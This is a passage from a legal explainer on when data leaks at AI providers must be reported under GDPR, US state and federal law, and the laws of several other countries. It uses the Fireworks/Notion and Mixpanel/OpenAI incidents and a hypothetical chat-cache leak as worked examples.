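Fireworks AI runs models for other companies. Notion, which makes workplace software with a built-in AI assistant, used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. If an employer put staff or client data into those chats, the employer would normally be the controller, Notion its processor and Fireworks a sub-processor.

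Fireworks in turn relied on another company, a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals attacked the provider on 23 October 2026 and reached those machines the next day. The breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

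Notion (2026) published a timeline of what it then heard from Fireworks.

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2, evening | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of data. Notion finds only synthetic test data in it. |
| 3, morning | Notion has disconnected its systems from Fireworks. |
| 4 | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks. |
| 6 | Fireworks warns that attackers may have accessed customer data. |
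| 8 | Fireworks confirms the final dataset. |
| 9 | Notion contacts the affected customers. |

The first notice didn't make Notion aware of a personal data breach, because it concerned synthetic test data, which are not about real people. The warning on 6 November warranted an investigation. Notion most plausibly reached reasonable certainty on 8 November, a Sunday, when it had the confirmed dataset and could see that it contained chat transcripts. Notion contacted its customers the next day.

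A German employer that first heard from Notion on 9 November had until 12 November to notify the authority, if it became aware on hearing the news. If an authority attributed what Notion knew on 8 November to the employer, the deadline was 11 November. If the clock started with Fireworks' warning on 6 November, the deadline would be 9 November, the day the employer first heard, which is a good reason not to attribute every suspicion in a chain to the controller at the top.

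Fireworks first notified Notion nine days after the intrusion on 24 October. That interval, before Notion's timeline begins, may be the one that matters most. Whether it was undue delay depends on when Fireworks discovered that the intruders had reached customers' data.

Notion's description also changed as it learned more. In an earlier notice, Notion called the exposed chats "unattributable", meaning that no label showed who wrote them or which workspace they came from. By 12 November, it said this was true for the vast majority of affected workspaces. Missing labels wouldn't necessarily take the chats outside the definition of personal data. Notion was able to contact the affected customers and let them review their data, so somebody could evidently still connect the text with its source.

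### From Mixpanel to OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI was waiting for news from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used to study how people used the website for its API. OpenAI is normally a processor for the text that businesses send through the API, but it collected these analytics for its own use, so it was probably the controller of the analytics data and Mixpanel was its processor.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that Mixpanel detected a smishing (text-message phishing) campaign on 8 November. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and shared the dataset with OpenAI on 25 November. OpenAI published its statement the next day, when it was already notifying the people affected.

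The exported data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. No chats or API requests leaked. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that the breach affected some ChatGPT users as well as API users, and said it had notified both groups at the same time.

If OpenAI became aware when it received the dataset on 25 November, the 72-hour deadline for any report to an authority was 28 November. The deadline was 16 days earlier, on 12 November, if Mixpanel's knowledge on 9 November counted as OpenAI's.

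The date and wording of Mixpanel's first notice would help to choose between them, but OpenAI's statement doesn't include either. If Mixpanel wrote that somebody had taken data about OpenAI's users, OpenAI could have sent a first report without knowing their names. If Mixpanel wrote only that it was looking into suspicious activity, OpenAI had grounds to wait, though it would have had to press for an answer. A controller in this position can ask its processor whether the exported file contains any of the controller's personal data, which may take much less time to answer than producing a complete list.

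### Deadlines in the invented example

The hypothetical provider received a user's report at 11:00 on Monday, reversed the cache change at 15:00 and had its log results at 10:00 on Tuesday. The German clinic did not know about the leak until the provider told it. Suppose the provider's contract has a 48-hour notification limit like Anthropic's, and the provider starts counting when it gets its log results and takes the full 48 hours.

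| Who reports, and on which reading | Aware from | 72 hours end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, early: the user's report was clear evidence | Monday, 11:00 | Thursday, 11:00 |
| Provider, late: only the log results gave reasonable certainty | Tuesday, 10:00 | Friday, 10:00 |
| Clinic, early: the provider's log results count as its knowledge | Tuesday, 10:00 | Friday, 10:00 |
| Clinic, late: it became aware when the notice arrived | Thursday, 10:00 | Sunday, 10:00 |

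The provider can defend the late reading, because a strange reply can be a hallucination and the investigation took 23 hours, just under the 24 that the EDPB allows its example bank. But this depends on why engineers reversed the change at 15:00 on Monday. If they had already seen one user's text in another user's session, the provider was aware by then and has until 15:00 on Thursday. If they reversed the change only as a precaution, Friday is still reasonable. Because a first report can be short, the provider would do well to aim for Thursday morning anyway.

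The clinic probably has until Sunday, but an authority that followed the Twitter reasoning might set the deadline at Friday, only 24 hours after the notice arrives. Weekends count towards the 72 hours. EU rules on time limits also require a period of two days or more to include at least two working days, so the clinic could argue for Monday, but it would be unwise to count on winning. Under the proposed 96-hour limit, every deadline in the table would fall a day later.

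The provider could remove most of the clinic's difficulty by sending the notice as soon as the log results arrive on Tuesday. The clinic would then have until Friday morning under both readings. The notice should include the identifier and time of the misdelivered request, because the clinic needs them to work out which patient to phone.

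## When a leak must be reported in the United States

The hypothetical cache fault also affected a clinic in California and American users of the provider's chat app. The GDPR covers almost any information about an identifiable person, but US state laws cover only listed types of data, so they don't apply to a leak of anything else, however harmful. Federal rules for health care, finance and publicly traded companies add duties, with their own tests for when a leak must be reported.

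### What California's law covers

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code applies to businesses that own or license computerised personal information. That should include a chat app's provider, since users normally license their chats to it under the terms of service. The amended text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines personal information as a person's last name and first name or initial in combination with at least one of these:

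- a social security number, or a number from a document such as a passport or driver's licence
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to use it
- medical or health insurance information
- biometric data used to check someone's identity
- genetic data
- data from automated licence plate readers

A username or email address also counts, even without a name, if it leaks with a password or security answer that gives access to an online account.

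Much of what people tell chatbots is not on this list, such as a named user's account of an affair, a home address, or a draft resignation letter.

The broadest item is medical information. The statute's definition lists a person's past health, any condition of mind or body, and treatment or diagnosis "by a health care professional". The more natural reading is that the quoted words limit only treatment and diagnosis. An AI provider might argue that they limit the whole list, so that a user's own remark about panic attacks wouldn't count. The choice between these readings affects a lot of text, because chat users often describe symptoms they have never shown a doctor.

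Whether a leak includes a name matters more in the United States than in Europe. If Ben receives only Ann's sentence "I've been taking lithium for six years", he has not received her name in combination with her health information. Under the GDPR, the sentence is still personal data if the provider can trace it to Ann's account. But if the fault delivers the whole context, Ben may receive both her name and her illness, even if they appear forty messages apart.

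### When a stranger has acquired the text

The duty to notify begins when an unauthorised person has acquired the information, or when the business reasonably believes so. It applies even if that person did not steal the information, and the section has no exception for leaks that are unlikely to cause harm.

It doesn't define acquisition either. A confirmation email sent to the wrong customer has clearly been acquired, and so has a reply saved in a stranger's chat history, because the stranger can open it again. Text that appeared briefly on a page is harder to classify. The provider could argue that the stranger saw it without acquiring it, but someone who has read a social security number can write it down.

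California's statute is hard to apply to possible exposures because the provider must notify residents whose own information someone has probably acquired. If 1 in 1,000 of the 1,900 requests led to a misdelivery, the provider can believe that strangers received one or two more texts, but it has no reason to believe that any particular user's text was among them. A provider with poor logs therefore has a better argument for not reporting a leak in California than in Europe, where it must show that a risk is unlikely.

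An exception covers an employee or agent who acquires the data in good faith for the business's purposes, as long as the data are not disclosed further. It applies to an engineer who reads a leaked reply to find its owner, but not to the customer who received the reply. The case of a researcher in the provider's bug-bounty programme is less clear, and the provider would have to show that the researcher was acting as its agent.

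### The vendor's notice and the 30 days

A business that holds listed data for someone else must tell the data's owner immediately after discovering that an unauthorised person has acquired the data. This duty is narrower than the processor's duty under the GDPR because it covers only listed types of data. An API provider rarely knows what a request contained, so here too it should tell the clinic about every misdelivery.

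Since 1 January 2026, California has given the owner of the data 30 calendar days to tell the people affected. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025) explains that when a vendor suffers the breach, the owner's 30 days run from the vendor's notice. California previously required notice without unreasonable delay but set no number of days.

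A business can still take longer if the police need it to, or if it needs time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The second reason could justify a delay after a cross-user leak, since matching replies to accounts can be slow. It is a weak reason to delay telling a user whose text the provider has already matched, because finding more victims doesn't change what that user needs to know.

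The notice must be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and use set headings. If the business was the source of the breach and exposed a Social Security number or government document number, any identity theft protection it offers must be free for at least 12 months. A business that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send a sample notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them, so regulators may never learn of a small leak.

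### Access and harm in other states

New York's statute (New York State Senate, *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information*, 2025) covers access to data as well as acquisition. To decide whether someone accessed the data, a business can look for signs that a stranger viewed them. Signs of acquisition include downloading and copying. A diagnosis that appeared on a stranger's screen for ten seconds is therefore a much clearer case of a reportable breach in New York than in California.

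In New York, any information that can identify the person is enough, even without a name, so an email address next to a diagnosis may qualify. The National Law Review reports that the state added medical and health insurance information to its list of covered data only on 21 March 2025.

But New York does not require a business to notify the people affected if someone with authorised access inadvertently disclosed the data and the business reasonably determines that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. If login details leaked, emotional harm must also be unlikely. The business must keep a written record of its reasoning for five years and, if the incident affects more than 500 New Yorkers, send it to the attorney general within ten days.

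It isn't clear whether this exception covers a software fault. The wording fits the case of an employee who emails a file to the wrong address. A provider could argue that it is a person authorised to hold the data and that its systems disclosed them inadvertently. Even if that argument succeeds, it still has to explain why a stranger is unlikely to misuse the text.

Florida also treats unauthorized access as a breach, but a business doesn't have to give notice if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that identity theft or other financial harm is unlikely. In Ohio, an incident is a breach only if it creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. Ohio's definition of personal information doesn't include medical information.

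The table compares the results when a chat app sends one text to an unknown user. Each column gives the results for a writer who lives in that place.

| Text | EU | California | New York | Ohio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter to a landlord, with name and address | Tell the authority | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Question about the writer's bipolar disorder, with full name | Tell the authority and probably the writer | Tell the writer | Tell the writer, unless the exception applies | No notice |
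| The same question, with an email address but no name | Tell the authority and probably the writer | No notice | Tell the writer, unless the exception applies | No notice |
| Tax form with name and social security number | Tell the authority and probably the writer | Tell the writer | Tell the writer, unless the exception applies | Tell the writer if there is a material risk of fraud |

In New York, a business that notifies any resident must also tell the attorney general and other state agencies. If it knowingly or recklessly breaks the notification law, a court can impose a penalty of $5,000 or up to $20 per missing notice, whichever is greater. The per-notice total is capped at $250,000.

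States keep changing their lists and time limits. According to Mondaq's *2026 Data Breach Law Updates*, Oklahoma broadened its list in January 2026, in its first update since 2008. Pillsbury counts five other states with the same 30-day limit as California, including Colorado, Florida and New York. New York's limit is stricter because the state no longer allows extra time to assess the scope of a breach (Byte Back, 2025).

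### Searching the leaked text

The provider must search the text of a leaked conversation to learn which types of data it contains before it knows whether a state law applies, because a conversation has no column headings like those in a customer database.

A program can recognise some items by their form. A US social security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, though an order number can look the same. Passwords are harder to detect because a program will find "password: Sunshine42" but may miss "the Wi-Fi code is our dog's name and the year we moved". A passport number may be in an uploaded photo. Medical information has no fixed form, and the program must also determine whether the person named is the patient.

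Searching for rare data also produces many false alarms. About 0.24% of the shared conversations that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied disclosed health data. At that rate, roughly four of the 1,600 possible exposures outside the two clinics would disclose health data. Suppose a program catches 90% of such chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 19 chats, 16 of them false alarms. Someone could read 19 chats quickly, but if a fault affected a million users, the same program would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

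Someone then has to read the flagged chats, which exposes private text to more strangers. A provider can limit this by showing only the relevant passages to a few trained staff. It should have someone read all 12 confirmed misdeliveries.

The provider also needs to know where each person lives, because each state's law protects that state's residents. A subscriber's billing address usually shows this. For a free account, the provider may have only an email address and the rough location of an internet connection, and for someone mentioned in a chat it may have nothing. It is often easiest to apply the strictest plausible state law to everyone.

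Under a zero-retention agreement, the business customer may be the only party that still has any text to search, which is another reason to send the customer the request identifiers quickly.

### HIPAA and the clinic's provider

HIPAA makes much of this searching unnecessary because it covers almost any identifiable information that a clinic or health insurer holds about a patient. An AI provider that processes a clinic's patient notes through its API is normally a business associate, which is a company that handles such information on the clinic's behalf. The clinic must have a written agreement with the provider before sending the notes.

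The current rule, in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach. To rebut the presumption, the clinic or provider must show a low probability that someone has compromised the information. It has to consider at least four factors:

1. What information leaked, and how easily could someone identify the patient?
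2. Who received it?
3. Did anyone actually acquire or view it?
4. How far has the organisation reduced the risk?

Suppose the fault sends a note containing a named patient's diagnosis to another clinic. The first factor points towards a breach, but the second points the other way because the recipient's staff must also obey HIPAA. If the logs show that a program stored the note but nobody opened it, and the recipient confirms in writing that the note has been deleted, the sending clinic has a good case for not notifying. If the note went to an unknown developer instead, the second factor would also count against the clinic, and the clinic could rely less on a promise to delete the note.

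The rule also excludes a disclosure if the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient couldn't reasonably have kept the information. This might cover a reply that the receiving software rejected and never stored. It probably doesn't cover a reply shown on a screen, because the recipient could have copied or photographed it.

The presumption applies only after a disclosure. It doesn't establish that a faulty cache sent a particular note to anyone, so it is still hard to decide whether a possible exposure must be reported. But the clinic must notify each patient whose information it reasonably believes someone has accessed, and a high enough rate of misdelivery could support that belief.

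The provider must tell the clinic without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. The clinic then has the same limit for telling the patient. A breach counts as discovered once an organisation knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so neither can gain time by ignoring complaints.

If the provider is legally the clinic's agent, its knowledge counts as the clinic's, and both periods start together. Agency depends mainly on whether the clinic has the right to control how the provider does the work. A small clinic that accepts a large AI company's standard terms probably lacks that right, so its period would normally start when the provider notifies it. The starting point is more predictable than in Europe after the Twitter decision, because the test is in HIPAA's text.

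The clinic can delegate sending the letters to the AI provider. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, guidance from the federal health department that enforces HIPAA, suggests that the two consider which of them is better placed to notify the patient. That is usually the clinic, since a patient may mistake a letter from an unfamiliar AI company for a scam.

The clinic must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to HHS at the same time as it notifies the patients. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the clinic must also notify the media there. It must report a breach affecting fewer than 500 people to HHS within 60 days of the end of the calendar year in which it discovered the breach, so HHS may learn of a single misdelivered note more than a year after it leaked.

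### Health apps and financial firms

HIPAA doesn't cover someone who types their own symptoms into an ordinary consumer app, but the *Health Breach Notification Rule* may. This rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applies to personal health records held by companies outside HIPAA. The FTC amended it to make clear that it covers many health apps.

A personal health record is an electronic record that can draw health information from several sources and is mainly for the individual's own use. A diabetes app that combines a user's entries with glucose monitor readings fits this definition well, even if a language model generates its advice. A general chatbot fits less well if its only source of health information is what the user types. If it can also import laboratory results or fitness watch data, its provider would have trouble arguing that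 the rule doesn't apply.

The rule defines a breach as the acquisition of health information without the individual's authorisation. It presumes that anyone who had unauthorised access to the information also acquired it, unless the company has reliable evidence that they didn't. Wyrick Robbins' *Don't Call It a Breach Rule* notes that breaches now expressly include disclosures that exceed what the individual authorised. This goes further than the GDPR, which doesn't treat a company's deliberate sale of data as a breach of security. In 2023, for example, GoodRx, a medicine discount service, paid $1.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had shared users' health information with advertisers and failed to report it.

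After a leak, the app must notify its users without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days. It must tell the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people, and otherwise in a yearly report. A model provider that works for the app must notify the app, which then notifies the users.

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial firms that aren't banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), these firms must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorisation. The requirement took effect on 13 May 2024 (Covington, *FTC Finalizes New Notification Requirement for GLBA Safeguards Rule*, 2023).

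Most confirmed cross-user leaks would affect far too few people to fall under this rule. When a leak is large enough, the rule is easier to trigger than a state law because the customer information it covers isn't limited to a list of identity numbers. The rule also presumes that anyone who accessed the information acquired it. Alston & Bird observe that HIPAA and the FTC's health rule have a similar presumption but state breach laws don't. A tax firm whose assistant showed 600 clients' files to strangers would have to report to the FTC unless it had reliable evidence that nobody acquired them. State law would determine whether it also had to tell the clients.

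### Listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it explained that an accidental exposure of customer data can count as a cybersecurity incident even without an attack.

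A company must file its report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* notes that this period begins when the company determines that the incident is material, not when the incident happens. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

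Materiality doesn't depend only on the number of victims. Twelve misdelivered chats would hardly affect the finances of a company the size of Microsoft in most cases. But if one chat contained a large customer's unannounced merger plans, and several such customers cancelled their contracts, the company might have to file with the SEC. A leaked trade secret can be material even though it falls outside the GDPR and the state lists.

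A company can also disclose an incident that isn't material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) finds that companies increasingly do so under a different part of the form, Item 8.01. An investor who sees an Item 8.01 filing therefore can't assume that the leak was serious.

In a letter described by LexBlog, trade associations argue that the four-day limit makes companies disclose incidents that are still going on, which diverts staff and may alert the attackers. The risk of alerting attackers matters little for a cross-user leak, which usually has no attacker. Early disclosure is a stronger objection because early numbers are often wrong, though the rule lets a company leave out what it doesn't yet know and amend the filing later.

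### Misleading promises and lawsuits

The FTC can act even when no notification rule applies. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, including misleading claims about security. In 2020 the agency alleged that the video-call company Zoom had misled users about its encryption. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme.

An AI provider would risk a deception claim if it promised that no customer could ever see another's data while knowing that its caches didn't check who owned an entry. A single unexpected bug is weaker evidence of deception, particularly if the provider promised only reasonable safeguards. Telling users after a leak that nobody saw their chats could also be deceptive if the provider can't confirm this from its logs.

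FTC staff argued in 2022 that a company may violate Section 5 by failing to disclose a breach if people need the information to protect themselves. This could cover some leaks that the state lists omit, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. But this is the staff's view of a general law that sets no deadline or form for notices, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

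California also lets individuals sue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to the state's breach law, customers can sue for damages if a violation of the notification rules injures them. Separately, section 1798.150 of the Civil Code lets consumers sue over the leak itself if a larger business's failure to maintain reasonable security led to an unauthorised disclosure of listed data. They can claim between $107 and $799 per incident without proving any loss, or actual damages if those are higher.

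If all 12 misdelivered texts belonged to Californians and contained listed data, the fixed damages would come to at most $9,588, which is too little to attract a class action. With a million victims, the minimum would be $107 million. The claimants would still have to prove that the provider's security was unreasonable and that their own data reached someone. The second point would be hard to prove if the records showed only a possible exposure.

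Patients usually rely on a different statute, California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which lets each patient recover $1,000 for a negligent release of their records. In *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a case about a stolen computer, a state appeal court required evidence that an unauthorised person had viewed the records. A clinic could therefore have to notify its patients without owing them damages, as in the MediaMarktSaturn case.

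### The Californian clinic and the app user

Suppose the Californian clinic accounts for 150 of the 1,900 possible exposures and none of the 12 confirmed misdeliveries. If tests show that 1 in 1,000 requests led to a misdelivery, there is a 14% chance that at least one of its notes reached a stranger. The clinic can reasonably conclude that it has no disclosure to report under HIPAA or state law. It should write down the test results and its reasoning, because an investigator may ask for them.

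At a rate of 1 in 100, the chance that at least one patient's note leaked rises to 78%, but the clinic doesn't know whose. The cautious choice is to notify all 150 patients and explain the uncertainty, since the letters are cheap. The clinic could argue that it has no reasonable belief about any individual patient, whose own risk is only 1%, but it would then tell nobody about a disclosure that it thinks probably happened.

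Suppose instead that Tuesday's logs show that an unknown developer received one of the clinic's notes, with a patient's name and diagnosis. HIPAA presumes a breach, and the clinic has little evidence to rebut that. The note is also personal information under California law, which exempts a clinic covered by HIPAA only from its rules on what the notice must contain. The clinic therefore has to meet California's 30-day limit, even though HIPAA would allow 60 days. If the state licenses it as a clinic, another California law gives it 15 business days to tell the patient and the state health department. Many private doctors' practices don't need that licence.

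In the chat-app user's case, suppose that a woman in Sacramento wrote the letter to the landlord. It contains her name and address but nothing on California's list, so the provider has no duty to tell her. If she had mentioned that mould in the flat was making her asthma worse, the letter would contain medical information along with her name, and the provider would have to notify her. If she lived in Berlin, the provider would probably have to report either version to the authority.

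The table assumes that the letter mentions her asthma and that the provider tells both clinics on Thursday, 48 hours after it gets the log results.

| Duty | Period starts | Last day, counted from Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German clinic notifies the authority | Thursday | Day 5 |
| Provider tells the woman in Sacramento | Tuesday | Day 30 |
| Californian clinic tells its patient under section 1798.82 | Thursday | Day 32 |
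| Californian clinic tells its patient under HIPAA, if the provider is its agent | Tuesday | Day 60 |
| Californian clinic tells its patient under HIPAA, if the provider is independent | Thursday | Day 62 |

These deadlines are all outer limits. The provider already knows on Tuesday whose letter leaked and who received it, so it would struggle to explain to the woman in Sacramento why it waited another month to tell her.

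## Rules in other countries and in laws on AI incidents

The hypothetical provider's chat app also has users outside Europe and the United States. Most countries' notification laws, like the GDPR, cover any information about an identifiable person, but they differ in what makes a leak serious enough to report. The table shows the rules in six countries as of December 2026, except India's, which start later.

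| Country | Duty to tell the regulator | Duty to tell the people affected | Time limit for the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 1,000 or more people, sensitive data or identity numbers, or illegal outside access | Any confirmed leak, and some probable ones | 72 hours |
| Japan | Sensitive data, a risk of financial loss, possible wrongdoing, or more than 1,000 people | The same cases | First report normally within 3 to 5 days |
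| India, from May 2027 | Any breach | Any breach | Without delay, with details within 72 hours |
| Australia | Serious harm is likely despite remedial action | The same cases | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess |
| Canada | Real risk of significant harm | The same cases | As soon as feasible |
| Brazil | Significant effect on people's rights, plus a listed type of data or a large scale | The same cases | Three working days |

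In Japan, a company must report a leak of even one person's medical history. A leak of ordinary data normally has to affect more than 1,000 people to be reportable, so the letter to the landlord would not qualify. The duty also covers leaks that may have occurred. If more than 1,000 of the possible exposures involved people in Japan, the provider could have to report them without having confirmed any.

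Brazil's list includes sensitive, financial and login data, data about children and older people, and data protected by professional secrecy, such as a lawyer's notes about a client. The deadline of three working days applies to notifying both the regulator and the people affected, so a provider that got its log results on Tuesday would have until Friday to do both.

### South Korea and leaks that nobody has confirmed

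South Korea requires a company to tell people about any confirmed leak of their data within 72 hours, whatever the risk. Only reports to the regulator have a threshold. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act*, an English translation of the 2024 rules, exempts a company from reporting to the regulator if it has found how the data leaked and has recovered or deleted them, substantially reducing the risk. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists the same three triggers for a report to the regulator as the decree, even after this year's amendments.

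If the writer of the letter to the landlord were in Seoul, the provider would have to tell the writer but not the regulator, which is the reverse of what would probably be required for a writer in Berlin. In 2023, the Korean regulator fined OpenAI for reporting the ChatGPT leak late.

Since 11 September 2026, companies must also warn people about some unconfirmed leaks. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) describes two situations that require a warning. In the first, somebody has gained unauthorised access to a system and a leak seems likely, but the company can't tell whose data leaked. In the second, the company has confirmed that some people's data leaked, for example because criminals are trading it, and other people's data probably leaked too. The company must give the warning within 72 hours and explain how people can limit the damage.

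The second situation seems to fit the invented case, with its 12 confirmed misdeliveries and 1,900 possible exposures, but the duty may not cover the 1,900 users. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, described the draft decree more narrowly, saying that the first situation required illegal access and the second required proof that somebody was illegally trading or circulating the data. A faulty cache involves neither, so these users would fall outside the duty if the final decree kept that wording.

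They might also fall outside the rules because the probability of compromise is too low. MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026) summarises the test as a "high and reasonable likelihood" that someone has compromised a person's data. If 1 in 1,000 requests led to a misdelivery, each user's chance of being affected would be only 0.1%.

BSA objected that people who receive many warnings about leaks that never happened will stop reading them. It wanted the duty to apply only when there is a real risk of significant harm. The objection has some force here, since at that rate the provider would write to 1,900 people to reach about two whose data had leaked. The regulator has promised a guidance period until the end of 2027, longer than the 12-month grace period BSA requested.

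The amendment also extended the duty to notify to cover forgery, alteration and destruction of data, according to BKL's *Strengthening of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2026). A service that saves Ann's illness as a memory in Ben's account may therefore have to tell Ben as well as Ann.

A provider that sells API access in South Korea may have to do more than tell its business customer about a leak. BSA complains that Korean law places practically the same duties on processors as on controllers.

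### India's rule without a risk threshold

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires companies to report breaches of any severity. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at the DPDP Rules 2025* explains that a company that becomes aware of a breach must inform the people affected and the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, without delay. It must then send the Board a detailed report within 72 hours, unless the Board allows more time.

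Suppose the writer of the unsigned recipe request lives in Mumbai and the provider can trace the request to her account. Under the GDPR, the provider would only have to record the leak internally, but in India it would have to tell both her and the Board.

Under such a rule, companies can't avoid reporting a breach by underestimating the harm, which is easy to do when they don't understand a chat's context. But the Board will receive reports of leaked chats about trivial things like recipes and unit conversions. The rule also doesn't help with possible exposures, because the company still has to decide whether a breach occurred.

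India's data breach duties are not in force yet. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025) gives three start dates for different parts of the law: 14 November 2025, 14 November 2026 and 14 May 2027. Chambers' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Regime Takes Effect* places the breach rules in the last group and mentions talks about an earlier start for some large companies that already comply with the GDPR.

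Until then, a 2022 order from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, gives companies six hours to report incidents that include data breaches and data leaks. A provider that noticed the leak when its log results arrived at 10:00 on Tuesday would have until 16:00 that day to report it. The report goes to the agency, so the woman in Mumbai might not be told about the leak.

### Australia's exception for quick action

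A company in Australia doesn't have to notify anyone if it acts quickly enough to prevent serious harm. OAIC's *Part 4*, a chapter of guidance from the national privacy regulator, sets out three conditions for a reportable breach:

1. Someone has accessed, disclosed or lost personal information without authority.
2. Serious harm to at least one person is likely.
3. The company hasn't managed to prevent that harm by remedial action.

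The provider reversed its cache change after six hours, but this only stopped further leaks. To use the exception for the misdelivered diagnosis, it would have to act on the copy already sent, for example by deleting it before the recipient opened it. If an unknown user has already read the diagnosis, the provider can do little.

Australia's exception resembles the GDPR's exception for a controller that has since removed a high risk, but the GDPR's only spares the controller from telling the people affected. In Australia, the regulator may not hear of the breach either, so the exception relies on the company's own judgement that its action worked.

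"Likely" means more probable than not. If the clinic with 150 possible exposures and a 14% chance that at least one note reached a stranger were Australian, it would therefore have no duty to notify. Under the GDPR, it would struggle to call a risk unlikely. The Australian clinic would still have to investigate its suspicion, and OAIC's *Quick reference guide for responding to data breaches* gives 30 days for this assessment. A company that finds a reportable breach must then notify as soon as practicable.

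Australian law also divides the work differently between a clinic and its AI provider. According to OAIC, a cloud provider and its customer can both "hold" the same records, so both have the duty, but only one needs to carry it out. If neither does, both may have broken the law. In OAIC's example, thieves break into a company that stores a medical practice's paper records. The storage company works out what the thieves took, and the practice judges the harm and writes to the patients. An AI provider and a clinic could divide the work in the same way.

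The government published draft amendments on 31 August 2026. Sparke Helmore's *A new era for privacy in Australia* reports that companies would have 72 hours to tell the regulator once they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach meets the harm test. The GDPR period starts earlier, with awareness of the breach itself. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* (2026) adds that the draft would introduce separate roles for controllers and processors, which could replace the shared duty.

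### Canada's real risk of significant harm

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, requires a business to report a breach if it is reasonable to believe that the breach creates a "real risk of significant harm" to someone. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *What you need to know about mandatory reporting of breaches* counts humiliation, damage to reputation or relationships, and loss of employment as significant harms, as well as financial loss and identity theft. A leaked conversation can easily cause the first three. For example, a leak that shows a draft resignation letter to the writer's boss could be reportable in Canada, although the letter contains nothing on California's list of data types.

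The risk depends on how sensitive the information is and how likely it is to be misused. The regulator tells companies to consider who received the data when they judge the likelihood of misuse. The risk is lower if the recipient got the data by accident and is unlikely to share them, or if the recipient is known and has promised to destroy them. It is higher if the recipient is the affected person's ex-spouse or boss.

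The company would probably need to record the leak of the landlord letter only internally, because a random stranger has little use for the letter. It would probably have to report the leak of the diagnosis to both the regulator and the patient, even though only one patient is affected. It must keep a record of every breach for two years.

If the leak happens at a processor, the regulator normally expects the organisation that supplied the data to report it. For example, a clinic would report a leak at its AI provider. But a processor that also uses the data for its own purposes becomes responsible for that data too, much as under the GDPR.

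Canada sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a breach. Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, would replace PIPEDA and allow fines of up to 3% of global revenue (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Companies may not have to comply until years after the bill becomes law (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*, 2026). Two earlier attempts at reform died when Parliament's sessions ended.

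### The EU's cybersecurity rules

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to cloud providers. Its definition of cloud computing includes software that customers use over the internet, so it probably covers a company that sells access to a model by API, unless the company is small. After a "significant" incident, a provider must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

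An EU regulation in force since November 2024 sets numbers for "significant". A cross-user leak at a cloud provider could qualify in any of these ways:

- The data's confidentiality suffers because of "a suspectedly malicious action".
- The leak affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU, or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.
- The provider loses more than €500,000 directly, or more than 5% of its annual turnover if that is less.

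The invented leak had no attacker. Even if all 12 confirmed misdeliveries and all 1,900 possible exposures involved different users in the EU, they would exceed 5% of the service's EU users only if it had fewer than 38,240 users there. If only the 12 confirmed misdeliveries are counted, it would have to have fewer than 240. The leak therefore falls outside NIS2 unless the provider is very small or loses a lot of money.

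The same symptoms would be reportable if someone had caused them on purpose. Shi and colleagues exploited a security flaw to make a server greet Bob as Alice. If a criminal did this to a real customer of a cloud provider, the attack would meet the first condition, however few people it affected.

Outages have lower thresholds. A cloud service has a significant incident if it is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, except during planned maintenance. If engineers had shut down the hypothetical service for 40 minutes to stop the leak, the provider would have had to report the shutdown but not the leak.

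### The AI Act

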